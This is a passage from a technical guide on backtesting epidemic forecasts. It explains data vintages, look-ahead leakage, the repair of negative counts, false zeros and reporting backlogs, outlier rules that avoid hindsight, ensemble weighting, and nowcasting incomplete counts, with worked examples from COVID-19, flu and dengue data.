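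| Data used | Week 3 | Week 4 | Forecast for week 5 | Error against the settled 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vintage of week 4 | 144 | 160 | 160 × 160/144 ≈ 178 | −72 |
| Finalised data | 150 | 200 | 200 × 200/150 ≈ 267 | +17 |

The model is the same in both rows, but its error is more than four times as large on the data a forecaster would have had, and has the opposite sign. A tester using finalised data would conclude that the model slightly overshoots and might shrink its forecasts, which would make forecasts issued in real time worse.

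Incomplete reporting lowers this forecast in two ways. The latest count is only 80% complete, so the forecast starts too low. The previous count is more complete, at 96%, so growth also looks too slow. If c₀ and c₁ are the completeness of the latest count and the one before, the vintage forecast equals the finalised forecast multiplied by c₀²/c₁. Here the multiplier is 0.80²/0.96, or two thirds.

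Rebuilding the vintage makes the test realistic, but it doesn't improve the forecast of 178. Improving it requires a nowcast or some other correction for incomplete counts.

### Predictors, populations and definitions

Every input needs its own vintage, because different sources publish and revise on different days. When epiprocess merges two archives, it carries each series' last known value forward to dates when only the other series changed. In the merged file for California, the case rate for 1 June 2020 is available on 2 June, but the doctor-visit figure is blank until 6 June. Delphi's *Work with archive objects and data revisions* notes that such blanks can mean the source had not yet released the values. Filling them with later values would let the backtest use data that were unavailable at the forecast origin.

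Search data can change all the way back to the start of the series. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) combined past flu figures with Google searches to estimate current flu activity. One of its sources, Google Trends, scales each search term from 0 to 100, and past values change whenever Google rescales them or updates its algorithm. Yang and colleagues downloaded the same terms on 25 days in April 2015 and ran their model on each version. The standard deviation of the model's error across downloads was about 6% of the mean error. For an earlier search-based model it was 9% to 12%, so the effect of revisions depends on how heavily a model relies on the search data.

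The list of predictors must also be chosen using only data available at the forecast origin. For forecasts starting in April 2009, Yang and colleagues chose search terms using data up to the end of March. The list included "march vacation" and "basketball standings", which happen to rise and fall with the flu season. They chose again with data up to May 2010, and most of the new terms were about flu. Using the later list for the 2009 forecasts would have given them information that wasn't available at the time, even with the correct vintage of every search series.

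Population estimates are also revised, which is easy to overlook because they look like constants. If a county has 500 cases and an estimated population of 1,000,000, its rate is 50 per 100,000. If a later census puts the population at 1,050,000, the recalculated rate is 47.6, but no forecaster had that rate at the time. The macroforecast guide allows users to attach fixed columns to every vintage only if the values were known at the origin. Holidays usually meet that condition, while revised population estimates do not.

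A backtest should also use the case definitions in force at each forecast origin. The UK adopted its 28-day limit for COVID-19 deaths in August 2020, so a backtest with a July origin should use the earlier definition. Calculations that span several dates, such as growth rates, should use values from a single vintage. Subtracting a total under the old definition from one under the new would produce a large negative number of deaths.

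### When the version label is not the date of availability

An as-of query is reliable only if its date labels record when the data became available. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (Alfalah, 2026) examines a commercial archive of wind power, solar power and electricity demand forecasts for Great Britain, which traders use to bid in power auctions that close at fixed times. The archive labels each forecast run with the time its weather model started, but clients typically received the run about 2.8 to 6.7 hours later, and the values could change for up to another 2.7 hours after that.

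Rebuilding a trader's data by taking the latest run labelled before the auction closed can include forecasts the trader did not yet have. Alfalah checked this rule against the recorded publication times of 128,656 runs from ten weather-model set-ups, covering 2022 to 2026. For six of the ten, in at least one of the two auctions studied, on more than 99% of days the rule picked a run that clients did not yet have.

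For the US weather model GFS, the problem occurred almost only in summer. Its morning run came out at about 09:33 Universal Time. The day-ahead auction closed at 09:50 British time, which is 09:50 Universal Time in winter but 08:50 in summer. The rule therefore selected an unpublished run on 0.6% of winter days and 99.8% of summer days, so a check of the winter data alone would have found almost no errors.

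Alfalah compared three ways of choosing a run:

| The run must have ... before the auction closed | Remaining problem |
|---|---|
| started | Traders may not have had it |
| come out | The archive may hold values that changed afterwards |
| stopped changing | Some runs that traders could have used are left out |

He recommends using the strictest rule for the main analysis and the second to check how much the choice matters. Publication delays change over time, so a tester can't measure them once and apply the same figure throughout. The delay for one model's morning run grew from 2.68 hours in late 2021 to 3.20 hours in late 2026, long enough for the run to miss the summer auction on almost every day of the last year.

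The apparent gain in accuracy from using leaked runs ranged from −9% to +24%, so leaked runs sometimes looked less accurate. Among the demand forecasts, the morning run was the most accurate and the midnight run the least, for unknown reasons, so choosing a newer run could increase the error. The study measured only the accuracy of these inputs, not how much a price model or trading strategy would have gained or lost.

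Disease archives have a milder form of the problem. COVIDcast's issue date is the day Delphi released a value, which may be later than the day the health department released it. This errs on the safe side, because the model gets slightly less data than a forecaster could have found. But a date alone isn't enough to tell whether the data came out before or after a forecast made that day. If the release time is unknown, the tester should use the previous day's vintage. According to the epiprocess code, a source may also overwrite its newest version under the same label, so a vintage taken today may not be reproducible tomorrow.

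### When the vintages are missing

Some sources don't revise their data, so it helps to check for revisions before looking for old vintages. McDonald lists Delphi's Facebook survey and Google's symptom searches as series whose first and final values are the same, so for these the tester only has to reproduce the latency. If nobody has documented the revisions, the tester can download the series twice, some months apart, and compare. Alfalah did this in June and October 2026. Auction prices had not changed, but the wind output values had changed for each of the last 32 days before the first download. The comparison can't detect revisions made before the first download, so it gives only a lower bound on the amount of revision.

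Public code repositories often contain old data by accident, because they save every version of each file. No simple versioned source existed for Canadian COVID-19 cases, so Delphi's *Sliding version-unaware and version-aware ARX forecasters across dates* builds one from the history of a GitHub repository kept by volunteers. The saved dates show when the volunteers updated the file, which may be later than when the province released the data. Our World in Data's *Access archived data* explains how to retrieve an old data set by rerunning an earlier version of the code. This recovers the old numbers only if the raw inputs were also kept, because code that downloads its inputs again will get the current values.

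Archived web pages are another source, though they often have gaps. Yang and colleagues rebuilt US flu vintages from the CDC's old weekly pages. For each forecast week, they trained their model only on figures for earlier weeks, as those figures stood in that week, and scored it against the finalised figures. The CDC had archived pages only from week 40 of each year to week 20 of the next, so they used finalised data for off-season weeks without a page and disclosed the substitution. They found that using vintages hardly changed their model's errors.

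That finding is convincing for regular flu seasons, which fall entirely within the archived weeks. It is weaker for the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which spread through the summer, because about half of the test period for that outbreak, late March to late December, fell in weeks without archived pages. A tester who makes the same kind of substitution should mark the affected origins and report their scores separately.

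When there is no record of the values first reported in the early years, the tester can simulate the reporting delays. Delphi's emergency department series has values back to October 2022, but its report dates begin only in April 2024. The tester can estimate how quickly values settle in the later period and apply that pattern to the earlier one. In the five-week example, multiplying the settled counts for weeks 3 and 4 by 96% and 80% gives the true vintage.

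Fixed percentages would make the test too easy, because a model could learn them and undo the delay exactly. Drawing whole revision histories at random from real weeks is better, because the counts for some weeks will then arrive unusually late. Even then, the simulation will probably miss the effects of rare audits and cleared backlogs. It also assumes that reporting was as fast in 2022 as in 2024.

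The tester could instead drop all recent data that might still change. This is safe if the cut-off is long enough, but the wind data would need a cut-off of at least 32 days, which would more than double the steps in a four-week forecast.

If none of this is possible, finalised data are still usable for developing a method or finding programming errors. The write-up should give the download date, name the series without vintages and avoid presenting the scores as real-time performance. Meanwhile, the tester can start saving a dated copy of every input each time they issue a forecast, in line with Alfalah's advice to "audit the past, record the future". After one season, those copies will support a proper backtest.

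## Negative, zero and implausible values in the training data

A correctly rebuilt vintage contains the errors that were in the data on that date. Forecasters at the time had to handle days with −70 reported cases and Sundays with zero, so a backtest has to include the forecasting method's routine for handling these values.

### How the artefacts arise

Many health departments published a running total of COVID-19 cases, and users subtracted each day's total from the next to get the daily count. The result is negative whenever a correction removes more cases than the department adds that day. Santa Barbara County in California reported a total of 2,742 cases on 26 June 2020 and 2,712 the next day, which gives −30 new cases. *A Multi-Period Curve Fitting Model* (Majeed, Li and colleagues, 2022) attributes negative counts to agencies correcting the latest total but not the earlier ones.

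Agencies lower their totals for several reasons. According to the data supplier for *Dataset of COVID-19 outbreak and potential predictive features in the USA* (Haratian, Fazelinia and colleagues, 2021), the negative counts arose because agencies had re-examined medical records and found that their earlier totals were too high. An agency may also move a case to another county, which lowers the first county's count and raises the second's.

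A third reason is a change of definition. *Critical Periods, Critical Time Points and Day-of-the-Week Effects* (Simpson, Lauren and colleagues, 2022) covers Middlesex County, Massachusetts, from March 2020 to November 2021. Its data came from the Johns Hopkins University repository, a common source for COVID-19 forecasters, and included negative case counts on three days and negative death counts on four. The negative case counts ranged from −16 to −69. One fell on 3 September 2020, the day Massachusetts stopped accepting antibody tests as evidence of a probable case and removed 8,051 cases statewide. The state's own figures for the county had no negative count that day.

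Negative values are rare. Miller, Charepoo and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of COVID-19 data*, compared five US sources for March to June 2020. Negative values made up 0.77% of daily case counts for counties and 0.05% for states. For daily death counts, the shares were 0.21% for counties and 0.15% for states. Transfers of cases between counties cancel out in a state total, which may explain part of the difference in the case shares.

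Negative counts are rare, but most series contain at least one. In the data behind *Clinical, social, and policy factors in COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Madlock-Brown, Wilkens and colleagues, 2022), fewer than 1% of values were negative, but about 66% of counties had at least one. If each day had an independent 0.77% chance of a negative count, 54% of 100-day training windows would include one.

Spikes come from backlogs, as when Ohio reported a large batch of earlier deaths in the week ending 13 February 2021. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in training ensembles to forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths*, found that about a third of the forecasts submitted that week predicted far more deaths than Ohio had ever reported. By 22 February the deaths had been moved to earlier weeks, so a backtest on finalised data would not include the spike and would miss this problem.

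False zeros appear when nobody updates a running total. Simpson and colleagues found zeros in the Johns Hopkins data on eight holidays, including Thanksgiving and Christmas, and on every weekend day from 3 July 2021. The state's own file had blanks on those days. The Johns Hopkins series had no missing values, so a routine check for missing data would not have caught the false zeros.

### Repairing a negative count

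Suppose the totals on six successive days are 1,000, 1,040, 1,085, 1,015, 1,060 and 1,110. The usual repairs give very different daily counts:

| Repair | Daily counts | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40, 45, −70, 45, 50 | 110 | 22 |
| Set the negative to zero | 40, 45, 0, 45, 50 | 180 | 36 |
| Carry it back into earlier days | 15, 0, 0, 45, 50 | 110 | 22 |
| Mark it missing and interpolate | 40, 45, 45, 45, 50 | 225 | 45 |

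A model that forecasts tomorrow's count as the average of the last five days would predict 36, 22 or 45, depending on the repair.

The −70 is a net figure. If 45 people tested positive on the third day, the agency must have removed 115 old cases. The right correction depends on when those cases entered the total.

Carrying the negative back is right if the excess entered the data in the previous day or two, for instance because someone loaded a laboratory's file twice. Haratian and colleagues set the negative day to zero and subtracted the excess from the day before. Their rule was to continue back if that day also went negative, which they never needed to do but the example here requires. Majeed and colleagues get the same result by working backwards from the latest total and lowering any total that exceeds the one after it, which here turns both 1,040 and 1,085 into 1,015.

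If the removed cases were months old, carrying the negative value back into the preceding counts makes the training data misleading. The resulting counts of 15, 0, 0, 45, 50 look like an epidemic that died out and then restarted, and a growth model will extrapolate the restart.

Interpolation is the better repair when a correction removes old cases or a definition changes, because the recent counts were roughly right and only the count for the day of the correction is unusable. The repaired counts correctly add up to 115 more than the change in the total, because the 115 removed cases belonged to earlier dates.

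After a change of definition, the older counts are also too high by the new standard. If the 115 cases were spread evenly through the history, the tester can multiply every earlier count by 970/1,085, or 0.894, which gives 36, 40, 45, 45, 50. Simpson and colleagues did something similar for Middlesex County. They set each negative count to zero and subtracted the same number of cases from other days, one per day, so a count of −69 removed one case from each of 69 days. This approximation is sensible for the antibody cases, which had built up over months, but poor for a file loaded twice.

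Setting a negative count to zero is rarely right, because it leaves the excess in the earlier counts and adds a zero-case day that probably never happened. It is correct only if the removed cases were old and the day really had no new ones. Software often does it anyway. It is the default in the R package epinowcast, whose models can't handle negative counts, according to the manual page *Calculate incidence of new reports from cumulative reports*. The choice hardly matters for a single −1.

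A total may also dip by mistake and then recover. If the fifth total had been 1,170 instead of 1,060, the 1,015 would probably have been a typing error, and the daily counts would have been −70 and then 155. Madlock-Brown and colleagues replaced the totals in any dip of one to three days with the last total before it, and left the negative counts from longer dips in place. But on the first day of a dip, a forecaster can't know how long it will last. A backtest has to treat that day as the forecaster would have treated it then. The simplest way is to mark it missing until later totals show how long the dip lasted.

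Negative values also occur within the reporting triangle, which splits each count by lag. If the count for a week is first 120, then 144 and finally 139, the entries are 120, 24 and −5. The R package baselinenowcast adds the −5 to the previous lag's entry, giving 120, 19 and 0, according to RDocumentation's *preprocess_negative_values*. This keeps the week's total at 139, whereas setting the −5 to zero would leave it at 144. It also leaves other weeks unchanged, so it avoids the false collapse that carrying negatives back across days can cause. The package makes this adjustment by default, but users can switch it off. The choice of method affects current work because CDC's *Getting started* guide uses the package on successive reports of state hospital data.

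### False zeros, backlogs and weekly totals

Whether a zero is plausible depends on the usual count. Under a Poisson model, a county that averages one case a day has no cases on 37% of days, while a true zero is practically impossible in a county that averages 50. In the R package EpiNow2, the *apply_zero_threshold function* (2026) turns zeros into missing values when the seven-day average is above a threshold.

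Marking the zeros as missing doesn't fully correct the data if the next count includes the delayed cases. Suppose a county reports 0 on Saturday, 0 on Sunday and 90 on Monday. If the weekend is marked missing and Monday is left at 90, the model is trained on a Monday count three times the true number. Majeed and colleagues average the zeros with the first non-zero count after them, which here gives 30 for each day. For a forecast made on Sunday, Monday's count doesn't exist yet, so the weekend has to stay missing.

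Backlogs are harder because the spike alone doesn't show which dates the events belong to. Majeed and colleagues redistributed backlogged cases by hand, using reports from health departments. A backtest can do the same if the department had published its report by the forecast origin. A dated list of these reports helps ensure that the program applies each one only from its publication date.

Adding up daily counts into weeks removes many of these problems without any repair. Miller and colleagues give new cases for the same nine days in spring 2020 from three organisations that compiled health department figures:

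| Period | Aggregator 1 | Aggregator 2 | Aggregator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 24 April | 167 | 41 | 0 |
| Tuesday 28 April | −59 | 21 | 0 |
| Week from Friday 24 to Thursday 30 April | 207 | 200 | 207 |
| Week from Saturday 25 April to Friday 1 May | 40 | 207 | 207 |

For the week starting on Friday, the three sources almost agree, although their daily counts look unrelated. For the week starting on Saturday, the first aggregator's total is far too low, because that week includes the −59 but not the 167 it partly corrected. Weekly totals are therefore reliable only if an error and its correction fall in the same week.

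It is usually better to add up each week first and then repair any totals that are still implausible. Setting the −59 to zero before adding up would raise the first aggregator's Friday week from 207, which was fine, to 266.

However, a 100-day window contains only 14 full weeks, and weekly data take longer to show a change in the trend. Some artefacts also last longer than a week. In Texas, a period of reduced death reporting in October 2021 ended with a catch-up, so weekly totals were first too low and then too high.

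### What bad values do to a model

The Poisson distribution gives a count y the probability e^(−μ)μ^y/y!, where μ is the mean and y can be 0, 1, 2 and so on. A count of −70 has probability zero whatever the mean, so the log-likelihood of the whole series is minus infinity for every choice of parameters. The negative binomial fails in the same way because it covers the same range of counts. Some programs stop with an error, which makes the problem visible, but a program that silently drops the row can misalign every later day with its inputs.

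The likelihood can still be computed when the data contain a spike, but the spike distorts the fit. New Jersey's data had a one-day spike of nearly 1,800 deaths in June 2020, when the average was around 50. If a 30-day window has 29 days of 50 deaths and one of 1,800, Poisson and negative binomial models with a constant mean both estimate that mean as the plain average, 108. The negative binomial's estimated variance also rises sharply, so its forecast intervals for ordinary days become much too wide.

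A heavy-tailed likelihood limits the influence of extreme values. With a normal distribution of scale s, an observation at distance r from the estimated mean pulls on that estimate in proportion to r/s². With Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails, the pull is

(ν + 1)r / (νs² + r²)

where a smaller ν means heavier tails. With ν = 4 and s = 1, an observation 2 units away pulls with a force of 1.25, while one 10 units away pulls with only 0.48. Under the normal distribution the forces would be 2 and 10. The drawback is that the t distribution also discounts the first high counts of a real surge, so the model may react late.

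Log transforms make false zeros worse. Negative counts have no logarithm and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so modellers often add one to every count first. In a county with 400 cases a day, a false zero then drops the logged series from 6.0 to 0, while a backlog ten times the usual count raises it by only 2.3. Adding one doesn't fix negative counts, since −1 becomes zero and −8 becomes −7.

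Another option is to leave the bad value in the file but mask it, which means giving it zero weight in the loss, the total error that the model minimises in training:

loss = Σ wₜ × errorₜ / Σ wₜ, with wₜ = 0 on bad days and 1 on all others

Giving a bad value zero weight in training avoids inventing a replacement, but it removes the value only as a target. If a model predicts the next day from the last 12 counts, as some neural networks do, each bad value is a target once and an input 12 times. The tester also has to replace the input or drop those 12 examples. A bad value in the last 12 days before the forecast origin is also an input to the forecast itself, regardless of its weight in training.

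### Detecting outliers without hindsight

All these repairs require a rule for deciding which values are wrong. Like any other data processing in a backtest, that rule has to run again at every origin, using only that origin's vintage.

CMU Delphi's tool for detecting and correcting outliers works well on finished series. *Detect and correct outliers in signals* applies three methods to a year of daily cases in Florida and New Jersey. One flags counts too far from a rolling median, and the other two use smoothed trends with and without a weekly pattern. The tool replaced 22 of 730 values by majority vote of the three methods. It changed New Jersey's count for 19 July 2020 from −8 to 320, and Florida's for 12 July from 15,300 to 10,181.

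The data in that example are the vintage of 21 May 2022, so a forecaster in July 2020 could not have made the same replacements. The window also causes leakage because, according to the manual page for *detect_outlr*, it covers 21 days by default, centred on the day in question, and so includes ten later days. Majeed and colleagues preferred a centred seven-day average because it follows the current trend more closely than the CDC's average of the latest seven days. Centred methods benefit from later days, but these are missing at a forecast origin, so the rule is least reliable for the latest counts, which matter most to the forecast.

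To see how much those later days help, suppose a rule replaces any weekly count more than twice the median of a five-week window with that median. The first series below has a real surge and the second has a one-week backlog.

| Series | Weeks 1 to 5 | Week 6 | Week 7 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 100, 105, 98, 102, 100 | 210 | 430 | 860 |
| Backlog | 100, 105, 98, 102, 100 | 210 | 99 | 101 |

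With a centred window, the rule handles both series correctly. In the surge series, the median of weeks 4 to 8 is 210, so the rule keeps the 210. In the backlog series, the median is 101, so the rule replaces the 210.

A forecaster at the end of week 6 can compare that week's count only with the previous five weeks. Their median is 100, so the rule replaces the 210 with 100 in both series. In the surge, it later replaces 430 and 860 with 102 each, so the cleaned series ends at 100, 102, 102 even though cases have risen more than eightfold. A backtest that uses the centred rule would give the model data that no forecaster had at the time, with the start of every surge intact and every backlog removed.

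At week 6, no rule based on the counts alone can tell the two series apart, because they are identical up to that point. Hospital admissions might help, since they should eventually rise in a real surge but not after a backlog of old test results. The health department may also have announced the backlog. Without such information, the forecaster can make one forecast with the 210 and one without it, and mix the two distributions according to how often such jumps have turned out to be real. The resulting forecast will be wide, which reflects the actual uncertainty.

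Some filters use only past data. Villanustre, Chala and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling and tracking Covid-19 cases using Big Data analytics*, set negative changes to zero and capped each day's count at 1.25 times the highest count from roughly the past week. They reasoned that faster daily growth would mean each patient infecting more than ten others. This is true of growth that lasts many days, but a small county can easily go from 4 cases to 9 by chance. If the recent maximum is 20 and a real outbreak produces 60 cases in a day, the filter reduces that day's count to 25.

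The next day's cap is then 75, because the published formula uses unfiltered counts. The filter therefore adapts quickly to a surge, but a backlog of 1,800 also raises the cap to 2,250 for the next eight days and lets a second backlog through. Basing the cap on filtered counts would cap the second backlog, but it would also cap a real surge for longer.

Some filters try to distinguish a brief outlier from a lasting shift. CRAN, the main archive of R packages, lists one that replaces outliers automatically and also detects shifts. Detecting a shift takes several observations, so the forecaster still has to forecast the first few days of a surge before the filter can identify it. The backtest should include that delay and report scores for those days separately if there are enough of them.

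The cleaning code belongs inside the function that the backtest runs at each origin, before it fits the model. The same week may then have different values at different origins, as it would have for a forecaster working at the time. In the surge example, a centred rule run at the end of week 8 would restore the 210 that a trailing rule had removed at week 6.

### How Ray and colleagues trained their ensembles

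Bad data can also affect an ensemble forecast, even if the ensemble itself uses no case or death counts as inputs. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, studied this with nearly two years of forecasts from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. An untrained ensemble treats all its models equally. A trained one gives more weight to models that did well in the past, in this case over the previous 12 weeks. The weight of model m was

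wₘ = exp(−θ × rₘ) / Σ exp(−θ × rⱼ)

where rₘ is the model's recent error relative to a baseline, and the sum runs over all the models j. With θ = 0 all models have equal weight, and a larger θ favours the best ones more strongly. The team chose θ afresh each week, using past forecasts.

Artefacts can enter through the forecasts themselves. If nine models predict 500 deaths and one, distorted by a backlog, predicts 50,000, the mean is 5,450 and the median is still 500. In the Ohio case, the median ensemble gave a reasonable forecast even though a third of the forecasts were far too high. A trained ensemble that averaged its models did not give a reasonable forecast, even though it gave the extreme forecasts little weight. The hub removed outlying forecasts by hand in its early months and stopped when it switched from the mean to the median in July 2020. The median fails if more than half of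 the models, or models with more than half of the weight, make the same mistake.

Surges also make it risky to remove outlying forecasts automatically. At the start of new waves, no more than two models correctly predicted the exponential growth in cases. Their forecasts looked much like earlier ones for Florida and Texas that had wrongly predicted growth. A filter strict enough to remove those false alarms could also have removed the only good forecasts of the Omicron wave.

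Revisions can also affect an ensemble through the past errors that determine its weights. A good model can lose weight because it forecast a value that the agency later changed, and a model that always predicts too much can gain weight when counts are revised upwards. Ray and colleagues calculated the weights from the data available at each forecast date. They warned that training on revised data can give an ensemble a substantial advantage it would not have had in real time.

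In their 2021 article, Ray and colleagues suggested leaving out heavily revised values when training the weights. A backtest can do this only once the revision is public, so it would keep the Ohio spike at the 15 February origin and drop it from 22 February.

For the final comparison of ensembles, the 2022 study dropped forecasts whose observed weekly count was negative, but kept all other odd values because it was hard to set an objective standard for removing them. To check whether this mattered, the team removed forecasts of outliers, which they identified by looking at plots. They also looked for large revisions, defined as those that changed a value by at least 20 and by at least 40% of either the first or the final figure. If a week's value later had a large revision, they removed forecasts made in that week or the next three, except those made after the correction came out.

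This removed 531 of 19,256 combinations of place, forecast date and horizon, or 2.8%. The removed forecasts had larger errors than the rest, but removing them did not change the result of the comparison between ensemble methods. That is reassuring for ensembles built from the same models, since bad data that distort those models' forecasts make all the ensembles worse. The ranking of individual models could well change if their data are cleaned in different ways, so a backtest that compares them should include the same check.

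## Allowing for recent counts that are still incomplete

Even a correctly rebuilt and cleaned vintage has recent counts that are too low, because some reports haven't arrived. In the five-week example, the count for week 4 is 160 at the forecast origin and will settle at 200. A forecasting method can either adjust for this shortfall or ignore it.

### Options for the newest counts

Using the counts as reported adds little error to a forecast when first reports are nearly complete. In the example data from CDC's guide, California first reported 715 COVID-19 admissions for the week ending 14 December 2024 and later revised that to 722, a change of 1%. When first reports are only 80% complete, the error is much larger. The simple rule that repeats the last growth ratio then forecasts 178 for week 5, compared with 267 from settled data.

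Incomplete counts also make forecast intervals less reliable. Beesley, Osthus and Del Valle (2022), in *Addressing delayed case reporting in infectious disease forecast modeling*, simulated dengue epidemics in which only 5% of cases appeared in the first report. With uncorrected counts, 95% intervals contained the true count less than 10% of the time. Correcting the counts raised coverage to over 90%.

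A forecaster can instead drop the incomplete counts and forecast further ahead from the last settled one. Dropping weeks 3 and 4 of the example leaves 100 and 125, and three more weeks of 25% growth give 244 for week 5. That is close to the settled 250, but only because growth over those weeks averaged 26%. If the epidemic had peaked in week 3, the forecast would still have been 244. In the simulations by Beesley and colleagues, dropping recent weeks beat using them uncorrected only when first reports contained less than about half of the eventual cases.

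A third option is to train the model on past values at the same lag, so that its training inputs are as incomplete as those it will get at the origin. Each training example pairs a week's first-published count with the settled count for the following week. At the end of week 4, the only usable pair is 80 for week 1 and 125 for week 2. Their ratio, 1.5625, combines growth and completeness. Multiplying the latest count, 160, by this ratio gives a forecast of 250, which is exactly right because growth is 25% in both cases and completeness hasn't changed. This option needs a vintage for every training date as well as every origin, and the newest examples can't be used until their targets settle.

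A tester can also correct the forecasts and leave the inputs alone. In *Back2Future*, Kamarthi, Rodríguez and Prakash (2021) trained a neural network on the revision histories of COVID-19 deaths and 20 predictors, and used it to adjust the death forecasts of existing models. This improved leading models' forecasts by 6.65% to 11.24%. The method needs only a model's past forecasts, so it works even if the tester can't change the model.

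The last option is to nowcast the incomplete counts, then give the results to the forecasting model. This works with almost any model, but it adds a second source of error.

### Dividing by past completeness

The simplest nowcast divides each recent count by the share of reports that has usually arrived by that lag. This gives 160/0.80 = 200 for week 4 and 144/0.96 = 150 for week 3. The growth ratio is then 200/150 = 1.33 and the forecast for week 5 is 267, both the same as from settled data.

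The forecaster has to estimate those percentages from the reporting triangle. The chain-ladder method, which comes from insurance, does this one lag at a time:

1. Weeks 1 to 3 had 300 reports at lag 0 and 60 more at lag 1, a ratio of 0.2. Week 4 should therefore gain 160 × 0.2 = 32 reports at lag 1.
2. Weeks 1 and 2 had 216 reports by lag 1 and gained 9 at lag 2, a ratio of 1/24. Week 3 should therefore gain 144/24 = 6, and week 4 should gain (160 + 32)/24 = 8.

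These are exactly the missing counts, because completeness is constant in the example. Johnson and colleagues' baselinenowcast package uses this method. By default, it uses data covering three times the maximum delay, the lag after which the user treats counts as settled.

Division becomes erratic when very few reports arrive early. The first weekly count included only about 5% of dengue cases in Puerto Rico, so each reported case stands for 20. Three cases give a nowcast of 60, four give 80, and none gives zero even in the middle of an outbreak. Beesley and colleagues found that this sometimes produced very large errors in dengue forecasts. The baselinenowcast package adjusts its calculation when no cases have been reported yet.

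### When completeness changes unnoticed

Suppose reporting slows down, so that the first count for week 4 is only 70% complete, or speeds up, so that it is 90% complete. The forecaster doesn't know this and still divides by 0.80:

| True completeness of week 4 | First published count | Nowcast | Week 5 forecast with nowcast | Week 5 forecast without nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 140 | 175 | 204 | 136 |
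| 80% | 160 | 200 | 267 | 178 |
| 90% | 180 | 225 | 338 | 225 |

The settled count for week 5 is 250. After a slowdown, the nowcast still helps, leaving the forecast 46 too low instead of 114 too low. After a speed-up, it makes the forecast worse, leaving it 88 too high instead of only 25 too low.

Beesley and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they simulated much larger changes in completeness between seasons. When first reports went from 50% to 5% complete, corrections based on past seasons were too small but still better than none. When completeness rose from 5% to 50%, the same corrections produced very large errors, and the 95% intervals contained the true count only 10% to 60% of the time.

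They correct for this by estimating completeness from the last few weeks, dividing first reports by the latest counts for the same weeks. At the end of week 4 this gives (80 + 100 + 120)/(100 + 125 + 144), or 81%. The estimate is slightly too high because week 3's count is still incomplete, so the nowcast of 197 is slightly too low, which is the safer error. After the simulated changes, this local estimate raised the coverage of one-week forecasts from under 20% to about 95%.

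No estimate based on past reports can detect a change in reporting delay that began this week. If week 4 is only 70% complete, the first sign comes a week later, when week 4 gains more reports than expected. A long estimation window then dilutes that sign with older weeks. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* therefore fits its model only to the most recent days, going back no further than the longest delay it allows. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* warns that ignoring changes in the delay can severely bias a nowcast.

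In real data, unstable reporting can cancel the benefit of correcting incomplete counts. The completeness of US state flu data sometimes changed a lot between seasons. Beesley and colleagues compared seven ways of handling the reporting delay in these data. If all seven were equally good, each would come first in about 14% of weeks. Uncorrected counts came first in at least 17% of weeks, and in 25% with one of the two forecasting models.

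### Passing the nowcast's uncertainty into the forecast

A corrected count of 200 is an estimate, and a forecasting model that treats it as an observation will be overconfident. Suppose completeness at lag 0 has been 70%, 80% and 90% equally often. A first report of 160 could then be revised to 229, 200 or 178. With week 3 at 150, the growth rule gives week 5 forecasts of 348, 267 and 211 respectively.

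Let the model put a standard deviation of 30 around each forecast. A forecaster who passes on only the 200 issues a forecast with a standard deviation of 30. Mixing the three distributions adds the variance between their centres to the variance within each:

√(30² + 56.5²) ≈ 64

So the single corrected number makes the forecast less than half as wide as it should be.

The baselinenowcast package estimates this uncertainty from past errors. It repeats the nowcast as of several earlier dates, using only the reports available then, and compares the predicted number of missing reports with the number that later arrived. It then fits a negative binomial distribution for each lag, draws samples of the missing reports, and adds them to the reports already received.

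*Integrating nowcasts into an ensemble of data-driven forecasting models for SARI hospitalizations* (Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle, 2026) shows how to pass such a nowcast to any forecasting model. It uses weekly German data on hospital admissions for severe acute respiratory infections (SARI).

1. For each of the four most recent weeks, take 39 quantiles of the nowcast, from 2.5% to 97.5%.
2. Join the quantiles of equal level into 39 paths, so that one path has the 10% quantile in every week, another the 50% quantile, and so on.
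3. Run the forecasting model on each path.
4. Average the 39 predictive distributions.

Joining quantiles of equal level assumes that the nowcast errors in all four weeks go in the same direction. Wolffram and colleagues reran one model with the quantiles paired at random and got virtually the same scores, because only the latest week needed a large correction.

Replacing each incomplete count with a single corrected number can make forecast intervals miss the true count too often. Beesley and colleagues found that their 95% intervals for dengue contained the true count about 65% of the time when they divided each incomplete count by its completeness, and nearly 90% of the time when they drew several possible values for it.

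Brooks (2020), in *Pancasting*, found that a single corrected series can be worse than no correction. He simulated revisions to US flu data and passed them to several forecasting models. He scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome, so higher scores are better. One model used every simulated series, and its score rose from −2.81 to −2.62. Another averaged the simulations into one series and treated it as observed data, and its score fell from −4.65 to −5.01. A more lenient version of the score fell less, from −2.00 to −2.09.

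The problem also affects estimates of the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) presents a method that takes the counts as given. The paper leaves open how uncertainty in a nowcast should carry over into the estimates.

### Delphi-RF

Delphi-RF replaces the fixed division with a regression. The letters stand for "Revision Forecast", and Tang, Rumack and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams*, designed it for both counts and percentages. For a count, the core of the model is

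Q_τ[log(Y_L + 1)] = β₀ + β₁ log(A + 1) + other features

Here Y_L is the count as it will stand at a chosen target lag L, A is the seven-day average of the latest reported values, and Q_τ is the quantile at level τ. Dividing by completeness is roughly a special case. If reports are 80% complete, the log of the settled count is the log of the current count plus −log 0.80 ≈ 0.22.

The model has separate coefficients for each quantile, so it produces a distribution without assuming a shape such as the negative binomial. Fitting the 90% quantile penalises a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. A further penalty shrinks coefficients towards zero to limit overfitting.

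The other features include the days of the week of the reference and report dates, and whether the report falls in the first week of a month. The model also uses the latest seven-day averages ending one day and seven days earlier, and how much each has grown since its first release. Unusually fast growth in last week's figures after publication can signal that reporting has slowed.

Tang and colleagues fitted separate models for each place and for different lags. They also gave more weight to past days when the epidemic's level and trend were similar to the current ones.

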